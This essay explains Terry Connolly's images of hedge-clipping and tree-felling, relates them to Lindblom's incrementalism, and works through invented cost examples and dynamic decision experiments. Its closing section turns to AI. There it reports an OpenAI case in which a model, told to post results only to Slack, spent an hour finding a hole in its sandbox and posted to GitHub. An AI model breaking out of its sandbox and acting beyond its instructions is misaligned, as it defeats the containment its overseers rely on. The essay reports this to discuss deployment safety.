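# Hedge-clipping and tree-felling: Terry Connolly on acting in small steps and deciding once

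## What did Connolly mean by hedge-clipping and tree-felling?

Hedge-clipping and tree-felling are two images of how people decide. A gardener clips a hedge a little at a time, looking at it after each cut. A forester considers the lean of the trunk and the direction of the fall beforehand, then fells the tree once. The decision researcher Terry Connolly compared them in a 1988 book chapter, "Hedge-Clipping, Tree-Felling, and the Management of Ambiguity: The Need for New Images of Decision-Making", in *Managing Ambiguity and Change* (pp. 37–50). Ambiguity means being unclear about what the situation is or what one wants, which differs from not knowing the odds. For example, someone betting on a horse race knows what winning would be and is unsure only which horse will win.

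Connolly has a first degree in electrical engineering, a master's in sociology and a doctorate in organizational behavior, according to his University of Arizona staff page, *Terry Connolly*. He is professor emeritus of management and organizations at the university, and was president of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making in 1994–1995.

*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) includes a review of nine models of decision making by Raanan Lipshitz of the University of Haifa, who summarises Connolly's ideas in a few pages. Lipshitz paraphrases Connolly without quoting, so the definitions of the two terms and the conditions attached to them are in Lipshitz's words. Connolly may have emphasised different points.

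Lipshitz describes tree-felling as "action-last", meaning that a person plans or deliberates for a while and then makes a single decision. It suits important decisions with well-defined goals and a clear way of reaching them. In hedge-clipping, which he calls "action-first", the person decides in a series of steps. Lipshitz thinks this works better when precise goals are hard to define, such as the exact final shape of the hedge, and when no single action has much effect by itself. He adds that plans are less useful when the future is uncertain, and that reacting takes less mental effort than planning everything.

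"First" and "last" refer to the order of thought and action, while hedge-clipping and tree-felling also differ in the number of actions. The builders of a dam may plan for ten years and then build in stages, checking how the ground settles after each one. A driver who swerves to miss a child acts before thinking, and acts only once. Connolly's images fit the cases in which people either act first and take many small steps or think first and act once, and those cases are common enough to be worth naming.

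### The decision event

Connolly was objecting to an older picture of deciding, which he and Orasanu call the "decision event" in the opening chapter of the 1993 volume. In this picture, a decision maker, usually one person, surveys a fixed set of known options, weighs the likely consequences of each, and chooses. The goals used to judge the options are clear and stay the same over time. Orasanu and Connolly complain that decision researchers had focused mostly on this one part of deciding.

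One of their examples, adapted from Gary Klein's studies of fire crews, is a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander arrives and sees no smoke or flames at the front. He goes round the side and finds the laundry chute alight and the fire already in the basement ceiling. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above, and they report that it has spread beyond the second floor. Back at the front, he sees smoke pouring from the eaves. He calls in another unit and orders his crew to stop fighting the fire and search room by room for people. They get everyone out, but the fire guts the building.

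Orasanu and Connolly then rewrite the story as a decision event. The commander would list his possible actions: firefighters to the basement or to the roof, a search, more fire companies, water on the roof, protection for the neighbouring buildings. He would rate each action on every dimension he cares about, such as the lives of the occupants, the building itself and the danger to his crew, and he would give each dimension a weight. In the simplest version the score of an action *a* is a weighted sum:

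V(a) = w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + … + wₙrₙ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the rating of action a on dimension i, and wᵢ is that dimension's weight. The commander takes the action with the highest score.

By Klein's account, fire commanders instead put much of their effort into working out what kind of fire they face. They then draw on experience to come up with one plausible action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they foresee no bad effects, without asking whether another action would be better. This evidence comes from commanders' reports of their own thinking, and people do not always report that accurately. Even if these reports are inaccurate, the story of the burning building shows a problem with the formula. It needs ratings and weights before anyone acts, but both changed during the fire. The ratings changed when the crew reported back from inside, and the weights changed when the commander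 gave up the building for the sake of the people in it.

Orasanu and Connolly still have a use for the decision event. They call formal analysis useful when someone wants the best possible decision and the consequences are critical. They mention the siting of a nuclear power plant, which is a clear case of tree-felling.

### Lindblom's root and branch

Objections of this kind were nearly thirty years old by 1988. In another chapter of the 1993 volume, Beach and Lipshitz name the political scientist Charles Lindblom among several organisational theorists who had tried early on to describe how people really decide. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) asks the reader to imagine an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every related value in order of importance, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and work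 out how much of each is worth how much of the others. He would then compare all possible policies, from abolishing all prices and markets to removing all public controls. Alternatively, he could take the fairly simple goal of keeping prices level, qualify it with a few others, and disregard most of the rest for the time being.

Lindblom's name for the comprehensive way is the "root" method. The modest way is the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons, and muddling through and incrementalism are its more familiar names. He sets the two against each other on five points, which the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a course page, prints side by side. In condensed form they are these:

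| | Root | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Settle values first, then study the policies | Choose values and study policies together |
| Means and ends | Fix the ends, then look for means | Choose both at once |
| Test of a good policy | Show that it is the best means to the ends | See whether the analysts agree on the policy itself |
| Scope | Take in every important factor | Leave out important outcomes, alternatives and values |
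| Theory | Lean on it heavily | Compare one small change after another, and need little of it |

The third row surprises readers most, and Lindblom defends it with the example of old-age insurance, which Congress kept agreeing to extend. According to the explanation he passes on, liberals wanted a stronger federal welfare programme, while conservatives wanted unions to press less hard for private pensions. The two sides could agree on the policy without sharing an objective by which to judge it correct.

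Lindblom argues that nobody can say how education, housing, employment and policing together encourage or discourage juvenile delinquency without a far more complete social theory than scholars had produced. An administrator choosing between two similar procedures for the juvenile courts needs much less theory, because it is enough to know how their effects differ, and the results of similar changes in the past are a guide. *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing*, a later assessment, concludes that Lindblom's criticism of the root method has stood up well, but that the picture for his own remedy is more mixed.

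In Connolly's hedge-clipping, acting supplies part of the analysis. Action also informs analysis in Lindblom's 1959 branch method, although Lindblom puts more weight on shortening the list of policies and asking whether people agree. In his fifth point, he writes that policy is "made and re-made endlessly". At each further step the administrator can test earlier predictions, and can often correct a past error fairly quickly. Objectives change too, because what people desire "continues to change under reconsideration", so action informs the goals as well as the facts.

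Agreement also separates the two methods less sharply than it seems to. Lindblom holds that it is the test of a good policy in both, because objectives have no validity beyond people's agreement on them. The root method requires agreement on the objectives, while the branch method relies on agreement wherever it can be found.

Lindblom and Connolly still had different problems in mind. Agreement matters to Lindblom because several people with different values have to settle on one policy. In Lipshitz's summary, Connolly is concerned with one person who doesn't need anyone's agreement but does not yet know what the situation is or what to want from it.

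Lindblom and Connolly also differ on the purpose of a small step. Lindblom's administrator takes one because it is a policy whose effects he can roughly foresee, and he learns from it as a by-product. Lipshitz sees Connolly's particular contribution as his emphasis on exploratory action, which a person takes at least partly to find something out. Orasanu and Connolly give a medical example. A physician prescribes drug A, and if the patient responds, the infection was disease X; if not, the physician tries drug B, which should help against disease Y. The prescription is both a treatment and a diagnostic test. Unlike the steps Lindblom's administrator takes, it isn't a small variation on an existing policy. The difference between the two authors is real but one of emphasis, and much of what people admire in hedge-clipping was already in Lindblom's work.

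### Two cycles

Connolly and W. G. Wagner developed the idea into a model in "Decision Cycles", also published in 1988. Lipshitz reprints the model's diagram and explains it. The model has three parts: the actual world, the person's mental map of it, and the person's values. The map and values together guide an action, which changes something in the world, and the person sees the result. This feedback corrects the map in the "perceptual cycle" and adjusts the goals behind the action in the "decisional cycle".

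A single cut to the hedge can change both what the gardener knows and what she wants. Suppose it goes deep and opens a brown patch. She learns how thin the layer of green is, which corrects her map. She then steps back and finds that with the top a little lower she can see the garden next door, and that she likes this. She might not have come to want the view just by thinking about the hedge as it stood. In terms of the weighted sum, the perceptual cycle revises the ratings and the decisional cycle revises the weights. A decision event allows neither revision once the choosing has begun. Orasanu and Connolly, referring to the model, say that people instead "think a little, act a little", look at what happened, and then do more of both.

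Lipshitz illustrates the model with two people who each want to buy a video cassette recorder. One has a clear idea of how much each feature is worth and how much to spend. This buyer has most to gain from finding out which brands fit, a search Lipshitz calls perceptual exploration. The other has only a vague notion of wanting a recorder. A table of brands and prices is of little use to this buyer, who has no way to judge them yet. The second buyer needs to discover what owning a recorder would be good for and which features are worth having, which Lipshitz calls evaluative exploration. Trying out a friend's recorder for an evening might help with this more than a week of reading.

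The example separates two kinds of ignorance: more information about the world would resolve the first buyer's, but the second buyer's might remain even with a complete catalogue. The buyers are not simply a tree-feller and a hedge-clipper, because both may well end up making a single purchase. Lipshitz uses the term "decision path" for the route a person takes between world, map and values, sometimes thinking first and sometimes acting first. The two buyers take different paths through the same model.

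The buyers are an illustration, though, and Lipshitz reports no observations of real ones. He also notes that Connolly had not tested his ideas empirically by 1993. Connolly relied on other people's research, which showed that managers prefer hedge-clipping to tree-felling. Evidence that managers work this way does not establish that they do better by it.

### The later retelling

The images appeared again in July 2021, without Connolly's name, in The Cynefin Co's *Pleaches, Liggers & the 'C' words* (2021), a post by Dave Snowden, a writer on management and complexity, on his company's blog. Snowden says that Bryce Hoffman, of the firm Red Team Thinking, had interviewed Gary Klein and reported the metaphor in an article for *Forbes*, and that he himself came across it in a tweet by a friend named Sonja. Hoffman and Klein also talked on Hoffman's podcast, mainly about ways to foresee how a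 plan might fail, according to ShadowBox Training's *The Thinking Leader Podcast featuring Gary Klein* (2021).

Snowden credits the idea to Klein, who had every opportunity to come across it through Connolly. Klein's firm organised the September 1989 workshop in Dayton, Ohio, that led to the 1993 book. Connolly took part in the workshop, and Klein was the book's first editor.

The meaning of the images had changed as they were passed on. In Sonja's tweet, someone cutting down a tree cannot stop halfway and reconsider, whereas someone trimming a hedge can change the plan along the way. Snowden agrees that trimming leaves more options than felling, and he connects this with the advice to act in a crisis in ways that keep options open for as long as possible. The University of Utah course page draws a similar rule from Lindblom, which is to increase the options available later, when people understand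 the situation better.

This claim is about whether a plan can still change once the work has begun. Lipshitz's conditions were that the goal is unclear and that little depends on any one cut. Clipping a hedge has all three features, which is why the image can carry either meaning, but in other cases one can occur without the others. The fire commander changed his plan halfway, from hoses to a search, even though a great deal depended on every order he gave. In a small bet on a coin toss, little is at stake, but the bettor cannot change sides once the coin has landed.

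Even with an open plan, only the steps still to come can be changed. The commander could not recover the minutes his crew had spent on the hoses, and a gardener cannot put back a cut twig.

Which property one has in mind matters in practice when the goal is unclear and the decision calls for a single large act. A couple may be quite unsure whether they want a child, and they cannot have one in small steps. By the tweet's test, having a child is plainly tree-felling. But it fits neither of Lipshitz's descriptions, because the goal is too vague for his tree-felling and far too much depends on the one act for his hedge-clipping.

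## Why can acting in small steps be more rational than analysing first?

The advantages that Lipshitz gives for hedge-clipping in Klein and colleagues amount to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Precise goals can be hard to state in advance.
2. A single small action costs little if it turns out to be wrong.
3. Plans lose value when the future is uncertain and goals are unclear, and sticking to a plan can then be dangerous.
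4. Reacting to feedback takes less mental effort than planning for everything.

Conclusion: under these conditions, it makes more sense to find one's way by acting than to think everything through first.

Lipshitz does not rank the premises, but the most important seems to be that a wrong step does little harm. The other three are reasons to expect little from thinking ahead, and someone could accept them all and still have no reason to act. The couple unsure whether they want a child might accept all three, but it doesn't follow that they should have a baby to find out.

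Dropping any other premise weakens the case for small steps less. A person with a clear goal may still need to act in small steps if she doesn't know how the world will respond. A gardener may be unsure what shape she wants even if she is certain about the future. And small steps can be the better choice even when thinking takes no time or effort, as the calculation below shows.

The argument also requires that the person learn something from each step, a premise missing from the list. A gardener who clips in the dark learns nothing, even if each cut takes little effort. Connolly later took up this kind of condition in *Action as a fast and frugal heuristic* (1999), where he argues that acting after little or no thought can give excellent results, but only in some settings, and he lists features those settings must have.

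### A hedge of unknown height

In this invented example, a hedge must come down by an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cm. Its owner will know the right height only when she sees it. Each cut carries a penalty of 1, as does each centimetre of error in the final height. Looking carries no penalty.

If she makes a single cut, her best choice is 50 cm. She will be wrong by 25 cm on average, so the expected cost is 26. If she instead takes off 10 cm at a time and stops as soon as the hedge reaches or passes the right height, she will on average make 5.5 clips and overshoot by 5 cm, for an expected cost of 10.5.

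More generally, if each cut costs c and each clip takes off s centimetres (where s divides evenly into 100), the expected cost is

C(s) = c(100/s + 1)/2 + s/2

The first term is the cost of cutting and the second is the overshoot. Smaller clips reduce the overshoot but require more cuts. When a cut costs 1, the best size for equal clips is exactly 10 cm.

Suppose the owner can study beforehand for free, perhaps by looking at photographs of other hedges, and that this narrows the range to R centimetres. A single cut to the middle of the range then costs 1 + R/4, which is less than 10.5 only if R is below 38 cm. The study therefore has to remove more than 60% of the uncertainty before a single cut does better than clipping in complete ignorance.

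Even this comparison is unfair to clipping, because the clipper could use the study too. With a range of 38 cm, she could cut to the middle of the range, look, and take off another 9.5 cm if the hedge was still too high. The average cost would be about 8.6, against 10.5 for the single cut. If she places both cuts as well as possible, the option of a second cut is worth having whenever the range is wider than about 7.5 cm. She would then be combining analysis with small steps, using the study to choose the first cut and looking at the hedge to decide whether to make another.

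The price of a cut matters as well. Clips of 10 cm lose to the single cut of 50 cm once each cut costs more than about 4.4. But larger clips can still win at that price, as these expected costs show:

| Cost of each cut | Single cut of 50 cm | Clips of 20 cm | Clips of 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 13 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 29 | 22 | 27 |
| 6 | 31 | 28 | 38 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 | 60 |

As cuts become more expensive, the owner should make fewer and larger ones. If each cut costs more than about 13, she should make only one, even if she can choose the size of every cut.

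In this example the goal is unclear and a wrong step does little harm, but the future is certain and thinking takes no effort. So the first two premises can support the conclusion by themselves, provided that each step is informative. The example also favours small steps because looking takes no effort and always gives the right answer.

### An action that is also a test

Each clip lowers the hedge and lets the owner see how a lower hedge looks. Orasanu and Connolly's physician likewise treats the patient by prescribing drug A and learns from the patient's response.

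Whether this beats running a laboratory test first depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the patient has either disease X or disease Y, that drug A cures only X, and that drug B cures only Y. Let p be the probability of X, w the full cost of a wrong course of treatment, including side effects and extra days of illness, and t the cost of a test that always identifies the disease. Starting with drug A adds an expected cost of (1 − p)w, while testing first adds t. The physician should therefore treat first if

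(1 − p)w < t

If a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has disease X, treating first with drug A is better as long as the burden of testing is more than a fifth of the burden of a wrong course of treatment. If drug A could kill a patient with disease Y, she should test first, because the argument for acting first assumes that mistakes do little harm. She also can't reliably infer the disease from the response to treatment if the patient might have recovered unaided, since drug A would then look effective when it wasn't.

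Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987) studied this choice experimentally in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*. They asked people to choose treatments for simulated patients with an unknown disease. They varied the riskiness of the treatments, which affects the chance to correct an earlier mistake, and whether subjects had an aid that made treatment results easier to interpret. Both factors affected performance. Most subjects did not use action-oriented strategies even when these would have worked better.

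In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, Bakken (1989) describes the subjects as relying too much on inference. He relates the finding to an earlier proposal by the psychologist Robin Hogarth that many decisions adjusted by feedback may work better than "one shot" decisions based on complex reasoning. The experiment shows that acting first can work better than diagnosing first, but because the patients were simulated, it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a real clinic. The subjects also behaved differently from those in the research on managers that Connolly relied on, who preferred to act first, perhaps because a medical task makes people feel that they ought to diagnose.

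Orasanu and Connolly also tell a story that supports the opposite conclusion. A banker wakes with agonising pain in his face and jaw. A hospital physician suspects stress and prescribes a painkiller and a sedative. A dentist later replaces two fillings, and an endodontist carries out a root canal, but the attacks get worse. Finally, a neurologist diagnoses trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes and prescribes a drug that ends the pain within two weeks.

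Each dental treatment was also a test, and each gave evidence against a dental cause. But ruling out teeth one by one did little to suggest a nerve disorder. Trial and error can only help people choose among explanations that somebody has thought of trying, and here a few minutes of thought by the right person helped more than all the earlier actions.

### Is this ordinary decision analysis?

A decision analyst could accept all of this and see nothing new in it, because decision analysis already measures what people gain by finding things out. This measure is called the value of information. In the simplest case, where the decision maker is neutral about risk, it is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain fact before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites a 1959 work by Robert Schlaifer for this definition, so the idea is as old as Lindblom's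 article.

If someone could tell the hedge's owner the right height beforehand, she would make one exact cut at a cost of 1 instead of 26, so the information is worth 25 to her. Clipping in small steps saves her 15.5 of that 25. The calculation uses only probabilities and costs, and an analyst would recommend clipping.

The owner could write down her whole procedure before picking up the shears: take off 10 cm, look, and repeat until the height is right. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) quotes the economist Ariel Rubinstein's general point that it makes no difference whether a fully rational person decides in advance how to respond to each possible finding or waits for the finding and then decides. On this view, hedge-clipping is one of the plans analysis can select.

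The objection also applies to the premise about mental effort. Thinking has no downside for Rubinstein's fully rational person, but analysts can include one in their models. In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, a person considers an investment that will lead to further decisions, depending on how things turn out. She can think about those decisions before investing or leave them until they arise. Thinking ahead lets her react faster later, but it delays the investment, and she prefers its returns sooner.

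If an investor faces only a few possible future decisions, she does best to plan for all of them. If she faces more, she should think through some of them and invest once the prospects look good enough. If there are so many that planning would be overwhelming, she should invest at once on her best guess and do all her thinking later. The investment is a single act that she cannot undo, so this result supports acting before thinking more than it supports taking small steps.

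The model also bears on the problem of deciding how much to think. Working out how much thought a problem deserves itself takes thought, as does deciding how much thought to give that question, and so on without end. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud suggest that one way out is to act on a best guess when the problem becomes overwhelming. An analyst who takes seriously the time and effort that analysis requires may therefore recommend acting first.

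### Unknown goals and changing goals

The main reply on Connolly's behalf is that the usual calculation takes the person's goals as given. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, writes that rational choice involves two guesses, one about future consequences and one about future preferences. Information about the world improves the first guess, but in the two-cycle model, feedback from acting can improve both.

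This is a good reply to an analyst who insists on fixed and known goals, but a weaker one to an analyst who treats the goals as another unknown. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) treat a person's utility function, the measure of how much she values each outcome, as unknown. They describe early exploration as an investment that yields information, and the more she explores early on, the sooner she can find out what she values.

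Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops the theory for people who are unsure of their preferences and learn about them through trial. Houlding argues that someone who accepts the traditional axioms of rational preference should maximise expected utility while allowing for her uncertainty about what she will like. Houlding also extends the value of information to this case. The hedge calculation already works this way, since the owner is unsure of her own taste. The arithmetic would be the same if the right height were a fact about the hedge rather than a matter of taste.

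Goals are harder to deal with when acting changes them. Suppose the gardener who came to like the view next door had begun by wanting privacy. If she would have liked the view all along, she has learned something about herself, and Houlding's approach can handle that. But the clipping may have given her a new taste. Taking off another 20 cm might then be worth −3 by her old goals and +5 by her new ones. An analyst can calculate both figures but needs a further principle to decide which should count.

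Hedge-clipping does not provide that principle either. It lets the owner make each remaining cut according to what she wants by then, while a single large cut commits her to what she wanted at the start. This is an advantage if her later goals deserve more trust because she has seen more, but sometimes they deserve less. A man who tries one cigarette after another to find out whether he likes smoking may come to want cigarettes very much, and he would have done better to decide once, beforehand. So the reply from changing goals shows a gap in the usual calculation, but it doesn't show that small steps are the more rational way to address it.

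The practical case for hedge-clipping is stronger, because people often cannot estimate the numbers an analysis needs. *Value of Information Four Examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that decision analysis tends to assume a complete and unbiased model. Choosing a career is more like a search, in which listing the options is probably harder than picking one, and the results of the first piece of research are hard to predict. The owner of the hedge could not have put a value on finding the view if it had never occurred to her that there might be one. She could have set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but the figure would have been little more than a guess.

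People who manage natural resources have faced uncertainty both about how a resource will respond and about parts of the decision itself, such as its objectives. In adaptive management, they use their own interventions to learn about the resource, and they can also use them to reconsider the decision. Williams and Brown (2018) report in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management* that there has been much work on theory and procedures for learning about the resource, but less progress on an explicit way for institutions to learn about the decision.

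## When does acting in small steps fail?

In his 1982 essay "On Taking Action Seriously", six years before his chapter on hedges and trees, Connolly quipped that "try a little one and see how it goes" is bad advice for anyone contemplating a nuclear war or a baby. Henry Mintzberg, a management writer who recommends "doing first" to people who are unsure how to proceed, quotes the quip in *Decision Making* (2016) as a warning about the drawbacks of that approach.

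Acting in small steps fails in Connolly's two examples for different reasons. A couple cannot have a child in small steps. A small nuclear war is conceivable, but whoever starts one cannot count on keeping it small. A couple who are unsure about having a child can still take small steps of another kind, such as looking after a niece for a week. They would learn something about life with a child, but not what it is like to care for one permanently.

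Connolly's 1999 paper on acting after little thought appeared in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. Todd summarizes the paper's conditions in the introduction to that issue, *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines*, and the wording here is Todd's. Small steps suit cases where information is costly or hard to get and incremental actions make useful progress. Careful felling suits all-or-nothing decisions with crucial, irreversible outcomes.

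Acting in small steps becomes a problem when a step is both large and permanent, or when someone cannot tell beforehand which of many seemingly small steps will turn out to be large. Irreversibility alone does not rule out small steps, since each clip of a hedge is also irreversible until the hedge grows back.

### A task that favours acting first

*Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1994) comes close to the test that Lipshitz found missing from Connolly's work, although its experiment builds on Kleinmuntz and Thomas's work with simulated patients. Forty students at the University of Utrecht each looked after a simulated runner, whose fitness appeared as a line on a screen. From time to time the line began to fall. Half of these falls were false alarms, in which fitness recovered on its own after dropping to 50 out of 100. The others had one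 of three causes, each with its own cure: a drink (30% of all falls), cooling (10%) or rest (10%).

A student could ask about four symptoms, at half a guilder each, or try a cure for one guilder. The right cure earned 2.50 guilders, and a collapse cost five.

Kerstholt first had a computer play the two strategies thousands of times in six conditions, with more or less time available. One program looked at all four symptoms and then tried the likeliest cure. The other gave a drink, then cooling, then rest, until something worked. Acting first earned more in all six conditions, partly because asking about every symptom cost as much as two wrong cures, and partly because a drink was right three times in five once the false alarms had passed. Waiting until fitness had fallen to 50 before starting treatment was the most profitable.

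Fourteen of the 40 students never asked about a symptom, and 16 always asked before treating. Half the group had 30 minutes of practice with a running total of their money, and the rest had 15 minutes without one. The longer practice raised the average final sum from 84 guilders to 97, but it hardly changed which strategy people used. Both groups finished with less than the 100 guilders they started with.

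Kerstholt designed the task so that acting first would win, which makes the result unsurprising. The diagnosing program also bought information about every symptom, and one that bought less might have done better. The design is more informative than the result because it shows the conditions that acting first needs. There were only three cures to try, a wrong one did no harm beyond its price and the seconds it took, and the line turned upwards when the student found the right one.

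Of these, feedback may matter most. *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Kleinmuntz, 1985) compared computer models of several strategies in another simulated medical task. Performance depended more on features related to feedback than on how clearly the symptoms pointed to a disease or how common each disease was.

### When results come late

Suppose the owner of the hedge of unknown height now sees it as it stood two clips ago. She still takes off 10 cm at a time and stops when the hedge she sees is short enough, but by then she has made two clips too many. Each adds 1 for the cut and 10 for the extra centimetres, so her expected cost rises from 10.5 to 32.5, compared with 26 for a single cut of 50 cm. With a delay of only one clip, her expected cost would be 21.5, still lower than for the single cut.

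If she knows about the delay, she can allow for it by making at most seven clips, or by switching to clips of 5 cm so that she removes less hedge before she sees the result. Either change brings the cost down to 25, but neither is much better than the single cut.

She does better to wait for a clear view after every clip. If each wait costs d, the expected cost is

10.5 + 5.5d

This is below 26 when d is less than about 2.8. Waiting has the same effect as raising the cost of each clip, so costly waits again favour fewer, larger clips. With d = 3, clips of 20 cm cost 22, while clips of 10 cm cost 27.

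Waiting helps here because a hedge more or less stands still, whereas a fire keeps spreading. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer and his colleagues studied this problem with NEWFIRE, a computer simulation in which the player, as fire chief, sends units across a map of a forest. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. "Dead time" is the time before the system starts to respond to a decision. A "time constant" is the time a decision needs to take effect, such as the journey to the fire. An "information delay" is the time between the effect and the news of it, which is the hedge owner's problem. Brehmer and Elg write that even minimal delays "wreak havoc" with people's strategies.

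*Achieving what cannot be done*, by Brehmer and Nählinder, summarises earlier studies in which players coped with travel time by sending many units to a fire at once, but had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that the difference arises because players can watch the units travel but have to infer the other delays.

Brehmer and Nählinder then asked how well players judge travel time. Ten students fought 28 fires each. Some fires were so close that one unit could put them out, and others were so far away that they would have spread to four squares before help arrived. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost one square to each close fire, which was the minimum, but 5.7 to each distant fire, where correct orders would have kept the loss to four. They had moved most of their units before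 the fires broke out, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from misjudging travel time.

Brehmer and Elg gave 46 students 60 practice fires that each needed one or two units, and showed them the right answer after every mistake. The students' choices did not change significantly over the 60 fires. Brehmer and Elg conclude that the students never learned the time constants and followed a rule of "better safe than sorry", sending more units than necessary.

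For a fire chief, hedge-clipping would mean sending one unit, seeing whether it copes and then sending another. If the fire spreads faster than the units travel, each response is too small by the time it arrives. A large first response wastes units on small fires, but it seems a reasonable policy for a chief who knows there is a delay and can't judge its length.

When people can reverse their steps, delay can instead lead them to overcorrect. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and is scalded, then turns it too far the other way. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, Hsiao and Richardson's review of 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997, describes the same pattern in an investment game. Players ignored how long an earlier correction took to have its full effect, corrected again too strongly, and then had to correct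 that too. Delays made performance worse in all but one of the relevant studies in the review.

The evidence on delays is mixed. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, could not show that the length of a delay mattered, but a stronger link between people's own actions and the disturbances they were trying to control did make them perform worse. *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure* reports that delays clearly affected performance in a scuba-diving simulator, though practice reduced the effect.

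Practice is easier to get in a game, which can be played again from the start. But even there, seeing the outcomes may not be enough. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports that information about outcomes had not improved performance in recent studies of such tasks. In the paper's own experiment, which used simulated software projects, people did best with "cognitive feedback", which roughly means help in seeing how the parts of the task affect one another. These results are hard to reconcile with the review by Hsiao and Richardson, who found that practice improved performance in almost every study. But they also report experiments in which people got better at controlling a system but no better at answering questions about how it worked.

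A patient person can wait out a delay of known length. Orasanu and Connolly, in the opening chapter of the book by Klein and colleagues, describe a harder problem, which is that people struggle to tell which action caused which result when the two are only loosely linked in time. Suppose the gardener clips in May, feeds the hedge in June and barely waters it in a dry July, and a brown patch appears in August. She will not learn which of the three caused it by waiting until September. She could find out by treating the two halves of the hedge differently next year, but she would have to plan that comparison before making the first cut.

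### When one cut can be disastrous

Suppose now that the owner sees the hedge clearly and without delay, but that cutting it can cause a loss of 1,000, which can happen only once. A single cut of 50 cm has a 1% chance of causing this loss, which adds 10 to the cut's expected cost and brings it to 36. The expected cost of clipping depends on how the risk changes with the size of the cut.

| How the danger depends on the cut | Chance of the loss when clipping | Expected cost of clipping |
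|---|---|---|
| The same for every cut | 5.3% | 64 |
| In proportion to the length removed | 1.1% | 21 |
| In proportion to the square of the length | 0.2% | 13 |

The first row describes an owner who has to climb a ladder for each cut. She can fall however little she takes off, and clipping means climbing the ladder 5.5 times on average instead of once. In the second row, the danger might be a cable hidden in the hedge. Several small cuts pass through about as much hedge as one large cut, so they are about as likely to hit it. The third row would fit a plant that recovers easily from light pruning but may die after severe pruning. Here small steps reduce both the danger and the error in the final height.

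The possibility of disaster is therefore a reason to ask whether the danger comes with each action or with the amount of change, but not by itself a reason to decide once. In another paper in the 1999 issue, Bullock and Todd looked at what happens when some wrong choices are lethal. By Todd's account, more complex strategies like Connolly's tree-felling then begin to have an advantage. This fits the first row if the extra thought makes the action safer or reduces the number of times anyone has to take it.

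Small steps are also a poor way to find out about a rare danger. An owner who clips her hedge a little at a time learns a lot about the right height but very little about the risk of falling off the ladder. About 95 in 100 owners who clip from the ladder will finish without falling, and many will conclude that it was safe. Suppose an owner starts out thinking that a 1% risk of falling per cut and no risk at all are equally likely. After six safe cuts, the chance she should give to the 1% risk has dropped only from 50% to about 48.5%.

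### Where a series of small steps can lead

The hedge's owner sees the whole hedge after each cut and can stop when she likes it. When many people do the cutting, there may be nobody who can see the whole and stop. A farmer who sells one field for building makes little difference to the district, so feedback on each sale doesn't reveal the harm. After a hundred sales the farmland is gone, though nobody decided that it should be. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) applies the idea to the loss of prime farmland, acid rain and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades, and argues that avoiding such effects requires a view of the whole.

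A single government that takes small steps can see what they add up to, but it may be starting from a bad policy. In a 1964 article, "Muddling Through – 'Science' or Inertia?", the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that Lindblom's method works only if people find the results of present policy broadly satisfactory, and if both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. If present policy is intolerable, a slightly better version will be intolerable too. If conditions are changing fast, the results of past changes are a poor guide to the next one.

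Lindblom answered critics of this kind in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979). He argued that small steps need not be slow, because they arouse less opposition than drastic proposals and a government can therefore take them quickly. A rapid series of small steps can change a policy more and sooner than an infrequent major reform.

Lindblom's answer to the worry about intolerable policies is a good one as long as the results of each step arrive before the next step is due. A government that changes its pension rules every year, when each change takes three years to show its effects, is like the owner who sees the hedge as it stood a few clips ago. It can wait for the results, but then it loses the speed that Lindblom's answer depends on.

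Speed also does not help when the intermediate stages are worse than either end. A country can drive safely on the left or on the right, but it could not change sides one street at a time. It would have to pick a date, repaint the roads and move the signs beforehand, and switch everyone over at once.

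## Which decisions about AI can be made in small steps?

Nobody seems to have applied Connolly's two images to AI in print, so neither he nor Lipshitz is responsible for the application that follows. AI companies use the term "iterative deployment" for something close to hedge-clipping. It means releasing AI systems in stages and using what they learn from each release to shape the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the makers of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, must get its alignment right on the first critical try. An aligned AI reliably acts as its makers intend. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a superintelligence is tree-felling, however many small steps lead up to it.

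### The case for releasing in stages

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends iterative deployment with an internal case. OpenAI had trained a model to work unaided for very long periods, and allowed limited use of it under monitoring. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat tool, but it followed the contest's rules, which say to post to the public site GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it from posting there, and then posted its result.

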